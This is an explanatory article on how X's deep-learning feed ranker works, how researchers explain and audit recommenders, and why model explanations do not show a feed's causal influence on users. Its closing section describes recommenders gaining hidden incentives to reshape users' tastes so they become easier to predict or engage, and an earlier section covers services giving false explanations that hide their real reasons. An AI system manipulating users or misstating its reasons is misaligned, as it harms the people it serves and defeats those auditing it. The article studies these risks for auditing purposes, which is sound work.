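# Transparency of machine-learning recommender systems and the auditing of their influence on users

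## How does a deep-learning recommender decide what people see?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user of a service. Large platforms hold far more items than anyone could look through, so their order largely determines what a person sees. Most big platforms now build these systems with deep learning, which means that engineers train many-layered neural networks on records of past behaviour instead of writing the rules by hand. The main component is a ranking model, a trained network that predicts a given user's engagement with a given item. Engagement means recorded actions such as likes, replies, shares and time spent watching.

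A few companies run these systems and keep most of the details private. Researchers and regulators have therefore pressed for transparency, meaning the disclosure of documents, data, code or experimental results that let people outside the platform check claims about the system. They also want audits, in which someone other than the developers runs structured tests of a system against a stated question or standard. Much of the public argument is about whether the order of a feed influences what people do, believe or feel. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a European Union law, sets transparency, risk and audit duties for online platforms, including special duties for "very large" ones with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. In December 2025 the EU fined the social network X 120 million euros for transparency failures, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*.

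X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published more of its recommender system than its competitors have of theirs. Twitter released an earlier version of the code in March 2023, and X published a rebuilt system in January 2026 and extended it in May. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that on 13 August the company added the numerical settings that its ranking uses, but not the user data on which it trains the model. Other platforms share the general design. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023 that recommenders built to maximise engagement follow a well-known template. Meta similarly says that Facebook's system gathers the posts a person could see, then uses thousands of signals to predict which will interest that person most.

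### Gathering candidates

When a user opens X's default feed, For You, the servers load the user's recent engagement history and list of followed accounts. They then collect candidates, the posts that might appear in the feed. According to the documentation that X (2026) published with its code, candidates come from two main sources. Thunder, an in-memory store of recent posts, supplies posts from accounts the user follows. Phoenix, a machine-learning system, searches for posts from all other accounts.

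Phoenix has to find a few promising posts among millions. Running a large model on every post for every user would take too long, so it starts with a faster comparison, the two-tower model. Each tower is a neural network that produces an embedding, a list of learned numbers that represents a user or a post. The user tower computes an embedding from a person's features and engagement history, and the candidate tower computes one of the same length from each post. Training adjusts both networks so that a user's embedding ends up near the embeddings of posts the user is likely to engage with.

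The recommender measures nearness with the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Suppose a user's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), one post's is (0.6, 0.8) and another's is (0.8, −0.6). The first post gets 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the second gets 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so the first is the better match. Real embeddings are longer. The small demonstration model in X's technical notes on *Phoenix* uses 128 numbers, and no engineer decides what any of them stands for.

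The method is fast because the two towers work separately. A post's embedding does not depend on who is looking, so the system can compute it once and compare it with any number of users. Google Cloud's guide to building such a system describes a first stage that cuts millions of items to hundreds and a second that cuts those to dozens. X's candidate pool is somewhat larger, at a few thousand posts per request from all sources combined, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code.

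Before the system scores posts, simple rules remove those the user should not see. These include duplicates, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, posts that are too old, posts from blocked accounts, and posts containing muted words.

### Predicting what the user will do

The surviving candidates go to the ranking model, a transformer that X adapted from Grok-1, a language model by its sister company xAI. A transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies large language models, takes in a sequence and uses a mechanism called attention to compute how much each element should influence the others. The elements here are the user, the posts in the user's history (with their authors and what the user did with each), and the candidate posts, rather than the pieces of text that a language model takes in.

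For every candidate, the model estimates the probability of each action the user might take. X's May documentation lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author and dwelling on the post, but also blocking or muting the author, reporting the post and pressing "not interested". In the August code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions, some of which are quantities, such as seconds of viewing, rather than probabilities.

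X blocks attention between candidate posts, so the model's prediction for each post depends on the user and the user's history but not on the other posts in the batch. A tester who holds the user's data and the model fixed should therefore get the same prediction for a post whichever other posts are in the batch. X also has a practical reason for this design, because it can store the scores and reuse them. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a refresh within three minutes can draw on the stored pool and skip the model altogether.

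In the 2023 system, engineers chose hundreds of features by hand, such as whether a post contained images or how many followers its author had, according to heise online. X states that it has since removed every hand-made feature and now relies on the transformer to determine relevance. The demonstration version takes a user's past behaviour as identifiers of posts and authors, with a code for each action, and looks up the matching embeddings. If people who like football posts engage with a post, training can place its embedding near those of other football posts without anyone labelling the topic.

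### Turning predictions into a score

A list of probabilities does not yet put posts in order. The system has to reduce it to one number, and it does so with a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight × P(action))

P(action) is the predicted probability that this user will take the action on this post. The company sets the weights, giving positive ones to actions it wants more of and negative ones to actions that signal annoyance.

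Much depends on the weights. In a hypothetical example with two posts and three actions, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 20 and a report −100.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score with reply weight 20 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Post A scores 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.30. Post B scores 0.05 + 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.55 and ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like A. If someone at the company cuts the reply weight to 5, A falls to 0.15 and B to 0.10, so A ranks first. This cut reverses the order even though the user, the posts and the model's predictions stay the same. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 7.5.

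X's actual weights in August 2026 included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action. It does not count actions that other people have taken. Social Media Today's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026) presented some of the weights as points per action, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). On 14 August, the day after the release, X added a note to the code to correct that claim. On average, the predicted probability of a report is less than a thousandth of that of a like, so with typical values the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

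Only the proportions between weights affect the order, because doubling all of them doubles every score. The weights change often, so each should be compared with the others from the same release. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading by a user named Mick of a release from after 24 November 2026, gives a weight of −55.72 for "not interested", against −43.2 in August. Measured in likes, the penalty shrank from about 86 to about 79, because the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708.

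### Filtering and mixing

X then adjusts the weighted sums by fixed rules before producing the feed, which seems slightly at odds with its statement that the transformer does all the heavy lifting. If one author has several posts among the candidates, the highest-scoring post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5 per cent, the third about 44 per cent, and so on down to a floor of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 per cent of their score. A further step spreads out similar posts. To help newcomers, the system can also lift one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth or sixteenth place if the post has had fewer than 1,000 views.

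According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the system then selects 50 posts and shows 35. It selects extra because a separate set of rules then removes or hides posts that classifiers have labelled as spam, violent or otherwise unsuitable. These rules are stricter for posts from strangers than for posts from accounts the user follows, so a post can be shown to its author's followers but hidden from everyone else. Finally, a program inserts advertisements and may reorder the ordinary posts so that each advertisement appears next to suitable ones.

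### The feedback loop in the training data

The company chooses the weights, but the network learns to estimate the probabilities from users' past engagement. X trains the production version of *Phoenix* continuously on live data. The log records what each user did with each post they saw, and training adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to those outcomes.

People can react only to what they have seen, and in a recommended feed the system chose most of that. Each ranking therefore helps produce the data that later models learn from. If the system never shows someone a post, it has no record of how that person would have responded. The lift for little-known authors partly counteracts this by showing posts to people whom the model had no strong reason to choose. Narayanan holds that training data matters much more than code, because the data contains the patterns of user behaviour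 that the algorithms use to make recommendations. Two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data.

A 2026 study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* suggests that the loop can amplify posts that conflict with users' values. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, asked them about their values, and collected their feeds through a browser extension. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that posts from followed accounts tended to match users' stated values, while the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to go against them. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, but people often replied to posts they disliked, and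 the system appeared to learn from those replies in particular. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Epstein attributes this to platforms using engagement as a stand-in for interest because it is easy to measure. An angry reply is then treated as a sign of interest, just as a friendly one is.

The study was observational, so the researchers inferred the loop from patterns in the feeds without changing anyone's ranking or seeing the loop start or stop. They also gathered their data before X introduced the 2026 system. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, nevertheless conceded the main point in response to the coverage, writing that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that provoke anger. Bier added that X had since given that predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude.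 The published code matches the claimed boost only loosely. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds a bonus of 15 added to the ordinary reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large, and the bonus applies only to original posts between people who follow each other. Outsiders have no evidence for the fall in ragebait beyond Bier's statement.

### Three things an audit can examine

People who ask what "the algorithm" does may mean quite different things by the term, and evidence that answers a question about one can be useless for another.

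Auditing the model means checking how its inputs relate to its predictions or scores. An auditor who had the model and the weights could confirm that post B outranks post A for a certain user when the reply weight is 20. Outsiders can now do some of this with X's system. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that they can run the ranker themselves, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

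Exposure is what a user is actually shown. It depends on the model, what other people posted that day, whom the user follows, which posts the filters removed and where the advertisements went. A change in exposure therefore can't be worked out from a change in the score alone. In 2023 Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned that this did not mean two to four times the audience. The true figure could be lower or higher, depending on the user and the post, and only the company could know it, provided it had run an experiment to measure it. Studying exposure requires records of real feeds, such as those Epstein and colleagues collected.

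A recommender's influence on users is the difference between what they do, believe or feel under one way of ranking and what they would have done, believed or felt under another. Suppose an auditor has established that the reply weight put B first and that a million people saw it there. Some of them were angry afterwards, but they might have been just as angry after reading A or spending the evening offline. Neither the model nor the record of what they saw shows how they would have felt, so the auditor has to estimate it, usually by comparing them with similar people whose feeds the platform or the researcher ranked differently.

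## What can explanations of the model show?

An explanation is an account of why the model gave an item its score or showed it to a user. In the hypothetical case of posts A and B on a system like X's, the weighted sum makes it easy to see that the predicted reply put B first. It is much harder to explain why the network gave that reply a probability of 0.03, because the number comes from a long calculation on the user's history.

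Researchers have tried to explain such predictions by estimating how much each input contributed, by finding the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse them, by tracing them to the training data, and by searching the network's internal activity for patterns that people can recognise.

### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the prediction. A common way to calculate the shares is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. *Shapley Value-driven Data Pruning for Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

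φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here n is the number of inputs, S is each set of inputs that excludes input i, and v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the inputs in S. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets that are the same size as S. The analyst adds input i to every combination of the others, records how much the prediction changes each time, and averages the changes so that each size of set counts equally.

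Suppose a model predicts the probability that someone will like a football post from whether they follow the club and whether they liked the author's last post. The model predicts 0.10 if neither is true, 0.30 if they only follow the club, 0.20 if they only liked the last post, and 0.60 if both are true.

| | Change when added first | Change when added second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the club | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.30 |
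| Liked the last post | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.20 |

The shares add up to 0.50, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.60. Together, the two facts add 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits this extra amount equally between them.

A network needs some input, so to calculate the result "with neither fact", the analyst has to fill the gap with an average value or a value from another user, and the choice changes the shares. The number of combinations also doubles with every input and passes a million at twenty, so practical programs such as SHAP usually estimate the shares. On X, which has dropped its hand-made features, the inputs would mostly be past engagements, and the shares would be assigned to particular posts that the user liked or replied to.

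Users may see very little of an explanation of this kind. *AI Can Enhance Creativity in Social Networks* (2024) describes an experiment in which a model recommended pairs of people to each participant. The researchers compared the SHAP values for the best pair with those for 14 alternatives and found the input that differed most. The participant then saw either "Recommended for better inspiration" or "Recommended for reducing idea redundancy", depending on which group that input belonged to.

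### Finding the change that would remove an item

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have led to a different recommendation. *The Dark Side of Explanations* (2023), which is about how attackers can exploit such explanations, defines one as the smallest set of a user's past interactions whose removal pushes an item out of the top k recommendations.

Suppose a cycling video has a score of 0.90 and needs more than 0.70 to stay in someone's top ten. Three earlier videos in the person's history contribute 0.15, 0.12 and 0.10 to that score. For simplicity, the contributions add up and the other candidates' scores don't change. Removing any one of the earlier videos leaves a score of at least 0.75, so the cycling video stays in the top ten. Removing any two leaves at most 0.68, so it drops out. The smallest explanation therefore contains two videos, but any of the three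 possible pairs would be accurate, so whoever writes the explanation can choose among them.

A real history contains an enormous number of possible sets, so finding the smallest one requires a search. The survey *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) describes an early method by Ghazimatin and colleagues that searches a graph of the user's actions for the fewest to remove. Other methods change the item instead of the history. The method in *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2021) looks for the smallest change to an item's aspects that would lower its score below that of the first item outside the list, and it penalizes each additional aspect changed. For example, it might find that a phone with a slightly worse battery would not have made the list.

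*From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) uses a language model to write short explanations of recommendations. The language model is given a set of interactions whose removal would change the top recommendation, along with a sample from the rest of the user's history.

### Tracing a recommendation to training data

Removing a video from someone's history can mean two things. The analyst can give the trained model a shorter history without changing the model, as *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* does. Or the analyst can ask what the model would have recommended if it had never learned from that record. Answering this requires training-data attribution, which *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) contrasts with attempts to understand a model's internal workings. Attribution can also examine the influence of other people's clicks,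 because the model learned from those too.

The direct method is to delete a record, train the model again and compare the two predictions. Doing this for every record would take as many training runs as there are records, so researchers estimate the answer with influence functions, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces back to robust statistics in the 1970s. In the textbook form, deleting record z from n training records changes a score s by about:

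(1/n) ∇s · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The term ∇ℓ(z) is the direction in which changing the model's parameters would most quickly worsen its fit to z. H describes how sharply the average training error curves around the current parameters, and ∇s describes how the score changes as the parameters change. The method gives a number for each training record, so the analyst can list the records that most raised or lowered the score.

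Recommender researchers have used the same estimate to find counterfactuals. According to *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022), a method called FIA estimates the effect of removing each past interaction and then picks a set to remove. A later method, ACCENT, also considers the item that would replace the recommended one.

*MAGIC* (2025) judges data attribution methods by how well they predict the way a model's output would change with different training data. Influence functions can do this poorly for large networks. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) criticises them for using only the finished model, so that they miss how a record affected the model during training and cannot separate the effects of different training stages. This objection seems especially relevant to a system like X's, which trains continuously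 and so never has a finished model.

### Looking for readable features inside the network

An auditor may also want to know what the network has learned in general. A transformer's hidden layer holds a list of numbers for each step of the user's history, but each number usually takes part in several unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a longer one in which most entries are zero, in the hope that each remaining entry will stand for one recognisable thing. It encodes the list x as h = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and decodes it as x̂ = W′h + b′. Training minimises:

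‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises activity in h. A larger λ leaves fewer active entries but a worse copy. Each entry of h is an internal feature, which the analyst interprets by looking at the items that activate it most.

Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, applied the method to GPTRec and BERT4Rec, two small transformers that predict a user's next item. They trained the recommenders on film ratings (MovieLens-20M) and listening histories (Music4All), without genre data. For each genre, they found the autoencoder feature that correlated with it most strongly, then did the same for the hidden layer's original activations.

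| Model and data | Mean correlation, original numbers | Mean correlation, internal features |
|---|---|---|
| GPTRec, films | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| BERT4Rec, films | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| GPTRec, music | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The correlations behind these averages varied widely by genre. For GPTRec on films, the best correlation was 0.71 for horror but 0.32 for drama and 0.29 for crime. For pop music, one of the original numbers correlated more strongly than any internal feature. Broad categories apparently split into several features. Some features were narrower than any genre label, such as one for *Star Wars* films and another for Japanese animation.

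A correlation does not prove that the recommender uses a feature, so the researchers also changed features while the model was running, a technique they call steering. When they set the science-fiction feature to +5 for one user, every film on the list became science fiction. For another user, whose list was originally all science fiction, a value of −2 removed all of it. Across all users, the share of each of the five genres they tested rose steadily with the value of its feature. Values between −2 and 2 mostly reduced the model's accuracy by less than 10 per cent, while those beyond 5 could reduce it severely.

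The team also trained an ordinary classifier on the same hidden layer, using genre labels. Its directions matched the genres much better than the sparse autoencoder's did, with a mean correlation of 0.7, and steered the recommendations about as well. An auditor who already knows what to look for may therefore not need a sparse autoencoder, though a sparse autoencoder can also find patterns that nobody thought to label.

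Sparse autoencoders work better on some recommenders than on others. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) trained 288 of them on models that compress a user's interactions and then reconstruct them. On film data, a sparse autoencoder limited to 32 active features per user kept 97 per cent of the accuracy of ELSA, a linear model. Mild steering moved ELSA's recommendations towards a chosen tag while keeping them relevant. With MultVAE, a deeper model, one of the two ways of choosing which feature to steer failed completely, and the other did worse than on ELSA.

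In two-tower systems, the kind X uses to gather candidates, a recommendation depends on how a user's embedding combines with an item's. In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) therefore trained an autoencoder to preserve the recommender's predictions as well as the embeddings. They tested it on two simple models of this type, using film and music data. In one model, the 50 films that most activated the autoencoder's "comedy" feature were all comedies, and the same held for horror and science fiction. In the other, fewer than half of the top 50 for "crime" carried that label, partly because the dataset's labels were incomplete. Both models also had a feature that responded to popular items of any genre. Raising one feature in Bob Dylan's embedding moved him into the top thirty for listeners who mainly played metal,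 pop or electronic music.

All of these experiments used research models and public datasets of films and songs labelled with genres or tags. Posts on a social network rarely have such labels, so an auditor would have less to check the features against.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation can state a true fact about the user and still misdescribe how the model chose a recommendation. For example, a user may be told that a post was recommended because they follow its author, which they do, even though the model would have recommended it anyway. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model computed.

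The usual test of an explanation is to remove whatever it cites and check whether the recommendation changes. *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022) deletes the cited items from the user's history, retrains the model and checks whether the recommended item is still at the top. The less likely it is to stay there, the better the explanation scores. Because two training runs can differ by chance, an auditor would also want to delete the same number of uncited items and compare the results.

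A tester using a sparse autoencoder can put the reconstructed numbers back into the recommender and check whether it behaves the same way. When Klenitskiy and colleagues did this, a standard measure of ranking accuracy fell from 0.100 to 0.098 with about 102 features active at a time, to 0.087 with about nine, and to 0.058 with about three. A description short enough to read at a glance can therefore describe a noticeably less accurate recommender than the real one. Arviv and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared the original top-thirty list with the reconstructed one. Putting more weight on the recommender's predictions made the lists more alike, but eventually made the features harder to interpret.

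Explanations written by a language model need a further check, because they may cite a set of past interactions that passes the removal test but add a plausible motive that the recommender never computed.

### Explanations shown to users

Few users can run these tests, so most see only the reasons that a platform chooses to display. TikTok began showing such reasons in December 2022, behind a question-mark icon on the video, according to Dazed.

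Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used automated test accounts to check TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. Because a program controlled everything each account did, the team could compare TikTok's stated reasons with a complete record of the account's behaviour and with the information attached to each video. Many explanations did not match this evidence. TikTok gave one account the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of its recommended videos, although the account had never posted a comment. Some generic reasons, such as the video's popularity in the user's country, appeared in every explanation, so they do little to explain why a user was shown one video instead of another.

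This design can only prove an explanation wrong. If the account had commented on similar videos, the explanation would have passed the check even if comments had no effect on the ranking. The mismatch also does not show whether TikTok was misleading people or had attached stock phrases carelessly.

The 34 per cent figure is out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to reproduce earlier test-account studies of the platform's recommendations, but changes to the app and its content made this difficult, and one-off findings often held only for a short time. A later study of user controls, *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found that the "Not Interested" button was the most effective explicit way to get rid of a topic, but that TikTok had made it hard to find in the interface. Many accounts' feeds filled with the topic again once they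 stopped using the button. Even a correct explanation may therefore give a user little lasting control.

Outsiders could also write the explanations themselves. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) models how personalized a feed is, using data from real users and automated accounts, and proposes giving users more detailed explanations of why they see particular videos. The researchers chose the factors in their model by intuition and acknowledge that the list is incomplete, so the explanations would describe their model of TikTok, which may not resemble TikTok's own.

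### Can a user detect a false explanation?

TikTok's mistakes were easy to catch because they included false statements about the account. A company that wanted to hide its real reasons could give false ones that are harder to detect. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such a company to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but blames something else, such as their shoes.

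Their argument concerns a remote service that gives yes-or-no decisions with reasons. Suppose the service bases its decisions on some facts it is willing to admit to and others it wants to hide, such as age. After making a decision, it constructs a second rule that uses only the facts it is willing to admit to and gives the same answer for this one person. It presents that rule as the explanation. The person can check that the stated facts are correct and that the decision follows from them, and both checks succeed.

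The service can always find such a rule, because the rule has to match only one decision. Half of all possible rules based on admissible facts match it, since each rule that gives the wrong answer for this person has an exact opposite that gives the right one. A single explanation therefore can't show a user that the service is hiding something. In the journal version, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) relate this to an earlier finding by Andreou and colleagues that Facebook's explanations of its advertisements were "incomplete and can be misleading".

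Comparing several people's explanations can expose the lie. In one example, two guests aged 49 and 62 arrive in the same disguise. The bouncer admits the younger guest and refuses the older one, blaming the disguise. Neither guest could detect the lie alone, but together they can see that the disguise was not the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an incoherent pair if they agree on every admissible fact but get different decisions. They prove that any service that relies on a hidden fact has at least one such pair, although in the worst case an auditor would have to try every possible input to find it.

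To see how hard the search is, they trained 30 small neural networks to rate bank customers as good or bad credit risks. They treated employment, sex and status, age, and being a foreigner as the hidden facts. Replacing one of these with another customer's value changed the decision in 0.27 to 2.27 per cent of cases, and replacing all four changed it in 4.25 per cent. They calculated that to be 99 per cent confident that no such pair existed, a user would have to test 160 pairs when swapping all four facts and 2,555 when swapping only sex and status. If the tests are independent, the reported rates imply fewer, 107 and about 1,700. Either way, that is too many for one person to test, but a program could do it unless the service limited the number of queries.

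Le Merrer and Trédan note that the comparison is even harder for recommenders, because recommending one item does not rule out recommending another. An auditor can partly avoid this problem by asking a yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular video appears in the top ten. But the reason "You commented on similar videos" does not imply that everyone who did so will see the video, so two users with the same comment history and different feeds would not contradict it. Users could detect a false reason by comparing their histories and feeds only if the platform had stated it as a definite rule.

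### Questions an auditor can answer

An auditor who can run the model does not have to rely on the company's explanations. To find out whether a user's recorded gender affects scores, the auditor can copy a profile, change only that entry and score the same items again. Repeating this over many profiles shows how much the scores differ and in which direction. This is in effect a deliberate search for incoherent pairs, but it compares exact scores instead of yes-or-no decisions.

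Many recommenders are not given users' gender but may infer it from what people watch or buy. An auditor can test for this by training a classifier to predict gender from the model's hidden layer. If the classifier succeeds, the layer contains information about gender, but the model may not use it. To check whether it does, the auditor can shift the hidden layer along the direction the classifier found and see whether the scores change.

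Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a simple, non-deep recommender they had trained on Amazon fashion data. They found six internal features, out of 50, that responded to women's clothing. Strengthening these features by half raised the share of women's products in 50 users' recommendations from 53 to 54 per cent, and halving them lowered it to 52, a change of about 25 places out of 2,500 in each direction. The researchers examined which products had moved and concluded that the features tracked particular categories, such as lingerie and flat shoes, and did not simply reflect a general gender label. The experiment therefore shows that the model has internal features that respond to women's clothing and slightly affect its rankings. It does not show whether the model treats women and men with similar tastes differently,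 which would require comparing such users.

An auditor can similarly test whether a recommender favours popular items. In *From Insight to Intervention*, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026) invented two groups of users, one that had interacted only with the most popular tenth of items and one only with the least popular tenth. They ran both groups' histories through SASRec, a transformer recommender, and measured which internal features differed most between the groups. They then weakened the features that responded to popular items and strengthened those that responded to obscure ones. On film, beer and restaurant data, this spread recommendations more evenly across items with little loss of accuracy.

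All of these tests stop at the scores or the list, so none of them measures an effect on users.

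## Why does explaining the model not explain its effect on users?

A ranking model predicts how someone will respond to a post, whereas influence is the difference between the effects of ranking posts one way and another. A model can predict responses almost perfectly without estimating influence.

Statisticians express influence with potential outcomes, meaning the results that would follow from each possible choice. Call each way of ranking a policy. For a user u, let Yᵤ(1) be some later outcome, such as an answer to a questionnaire about anger, if the platform uses policy 1, and let Yᵤ(0) be the same outcome if it uses policy 0. The influence of policy 1 on this user, compared with policy 0, is:

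Yᵤ(1) − Yᵤ(0)

Suppose a woman uses an algorithmic feed for three months and then rates her anger at 7 out of 10. If she would have given a 4 after three months with a chronological feed, the algorithmic feed's influence is 3 points. If she would have given a 7 anyway, it is zero. Nobody can observe the rating she would have given with the chronological feed, because she spent those months with the other one. Moving her to the chronological feed for the next three months doesn't reveal it either, since the news will have changed and she will bring along any habits she picked up.

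The formula also means that an algorithm's influence is defined only relative to a specific alternative. For example, a feed might make people angrier than a chronological feed would, but calmer than one ranked purely by predicted replies.

Nobody can observe even a single search query under two arrangements of the results at once, so Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, picked an arrangement at random for each query and compared the groups. Random assignment gives an estimate of the average effect, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0), but not of the effect on any one person. If a feed makes half its users 2 points angrier and the other half 2 points calmer, the average effect is zero even though the feed affected everyone.

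### Two worlds with the same log

A hypothetical video platform shows 500 of its 1,000 users a lot of fitness videos and the other 500 very few. According to its log, the first group engages with 60 per cent of the fitness videos it sees and the second group with 10 per cent. Engineers train a ranking model on this log, which learns to predict an engagement rate of 60 per cent for people with a long history of fitness videos and 10 per cent for everyone else.

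One possibility is that the 500 people already loved fitness videos when they joined, and the system identified them. They would engage 60 per cent of the time however many such videos they saw, and the others would stay at 10 per cent.

In another scenario, all 1,000 people started at 10 per cent. During the first week, the system happened to show 500 of them a lot of fitness videos, and they came to like them. The other 500 would have too if they had seen as many.

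The log starts after that first week, and the system has kept everyone's exposure steady since then.

| | Taste came first | Exposure created the taste |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement in the log, heavy exposure | 60% | 60% |
| Engagement in the log, light exposure | 10% | 10% |
| What the heavily exposed would have done with light exposure | 60% | 10% |
| Effect of heavy exposure | 0 points | 50 points |

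Since the two logs are identical, the same training procedure produces the same model from either. Any explanation calculated from the model and its training data is therefore identical, whether it divides the prediction among the model's inputs, traces it to training records or describes the network's internal features.

Counterfactual explanations are especially easy to misread. If an analyst deletes the fitness videos from a heavy user's history, the predicted engagement drops from 60 to 10 per cent in both worlds. This correctly describes what the model predicts for someone with a shorter history. But if the taste came first, the real person would still have engaged 60 per cent of the time without having watched those videos.

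More data of the same kind would not help, but records from the first week would, because they would show whether engagement started at 60 per cent or climbed from 10. Even a climb could have another cause, such as New Year's resolutions. Randomly assigning new users to heavy or light exposure would settle the matter. If tastes come first, both groups would average 35 per cent, since each would contain about as many enthusiasts as indifferent people. If exposure creates the taste, the heavy-exposure group would average 60 per cent and the light-exposure group 10. On real platforms, both explanations are probably partly true, and a mixture of the two could produce this same log with any average effect from 0 to 50 percentage points.

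### Other people's posts, users' tactics and time

The example assumes that the supply of videos never changes and that users only react to what they see. These assumptions don't hold on real platforms. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) note in *Performative Power* that creators may change the length, type or description of their videos to suit the model that ranks them. If a platform raises the weight on replies for everyone, more people may start writing posts designed to attract replies, which will then appear in other people's feeds. An auditor who changed the ranking for one user in a thousand would miss most of this effect. A claim about influence therefore has to specify whether the new policy applies to one person or to the whole platform.

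Users also try to steer their own feeds. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they had built. Their final sample of 657 people listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. A third group got no such information. The player picked every song at random, so the groups differed only in what they believed about the algorithm. The group that heard about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for the group that heard about listening time.

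The researchers had also told half the participants at the start that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These participants rated 3.6 more songs than the rest and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening in order to train the system.

Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, which could account for some of the extra ratings in the group that was told about likes. This explains less well why the group that was told about listening time rated 3.0 fewer songs than the group with no information, even though its instructions never mentioned the rating buttons. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of all participants reported using similar tactics on real platforms. Some said they ignored things they liked to avoid getting too much of the same.

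A like in a platform's log may reflect how the user thinks the algorithm works as well as what the user enjoys. A model trained on such likes could predict behaviour well under the current ranking but badly after the ranking changes. Disclosing how the ranking works may also change the data. Users who read that X gives copying a link a weight of 20 and a like a weight of 0.5 have a reason to copy links to the kinds of posts they want to see more of.

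The ranking model predicts a user's response to the next item, but influence may build up over thousands of items. If each day on a feed raised someone's interest in a topic by a tenth of a percentage point, a one-day test would detect almost nothing, yet the total after a year could be about 36 points. If the daily changes instead faded within a week, the one-day result would be about right. The model's predictions of the next click don't show whether the changes accumulate or fade.

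### Looking for an incentive to change users

Inspecting the model can still reveal whether the system would score better if it changed people. A recommender trained to predict accurately can improve by predicting people better or by making them more predictable. One trained to maximise engagement over months can score better by moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. An auditor may be able to spot either possibility from the training objective and the planning horizon (how far ahead the system counts rewards), without studying users.

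*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. The incentive is revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

They tested for hidden incentives with a simple game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating costs half a point now and adds one point in the next round. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained the programs to maximise only the current round's reward, which is always higher if they defect. Frequent cooperation would therefore mean that the programs were responding to the incentive to improve future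 rounds despite this training.

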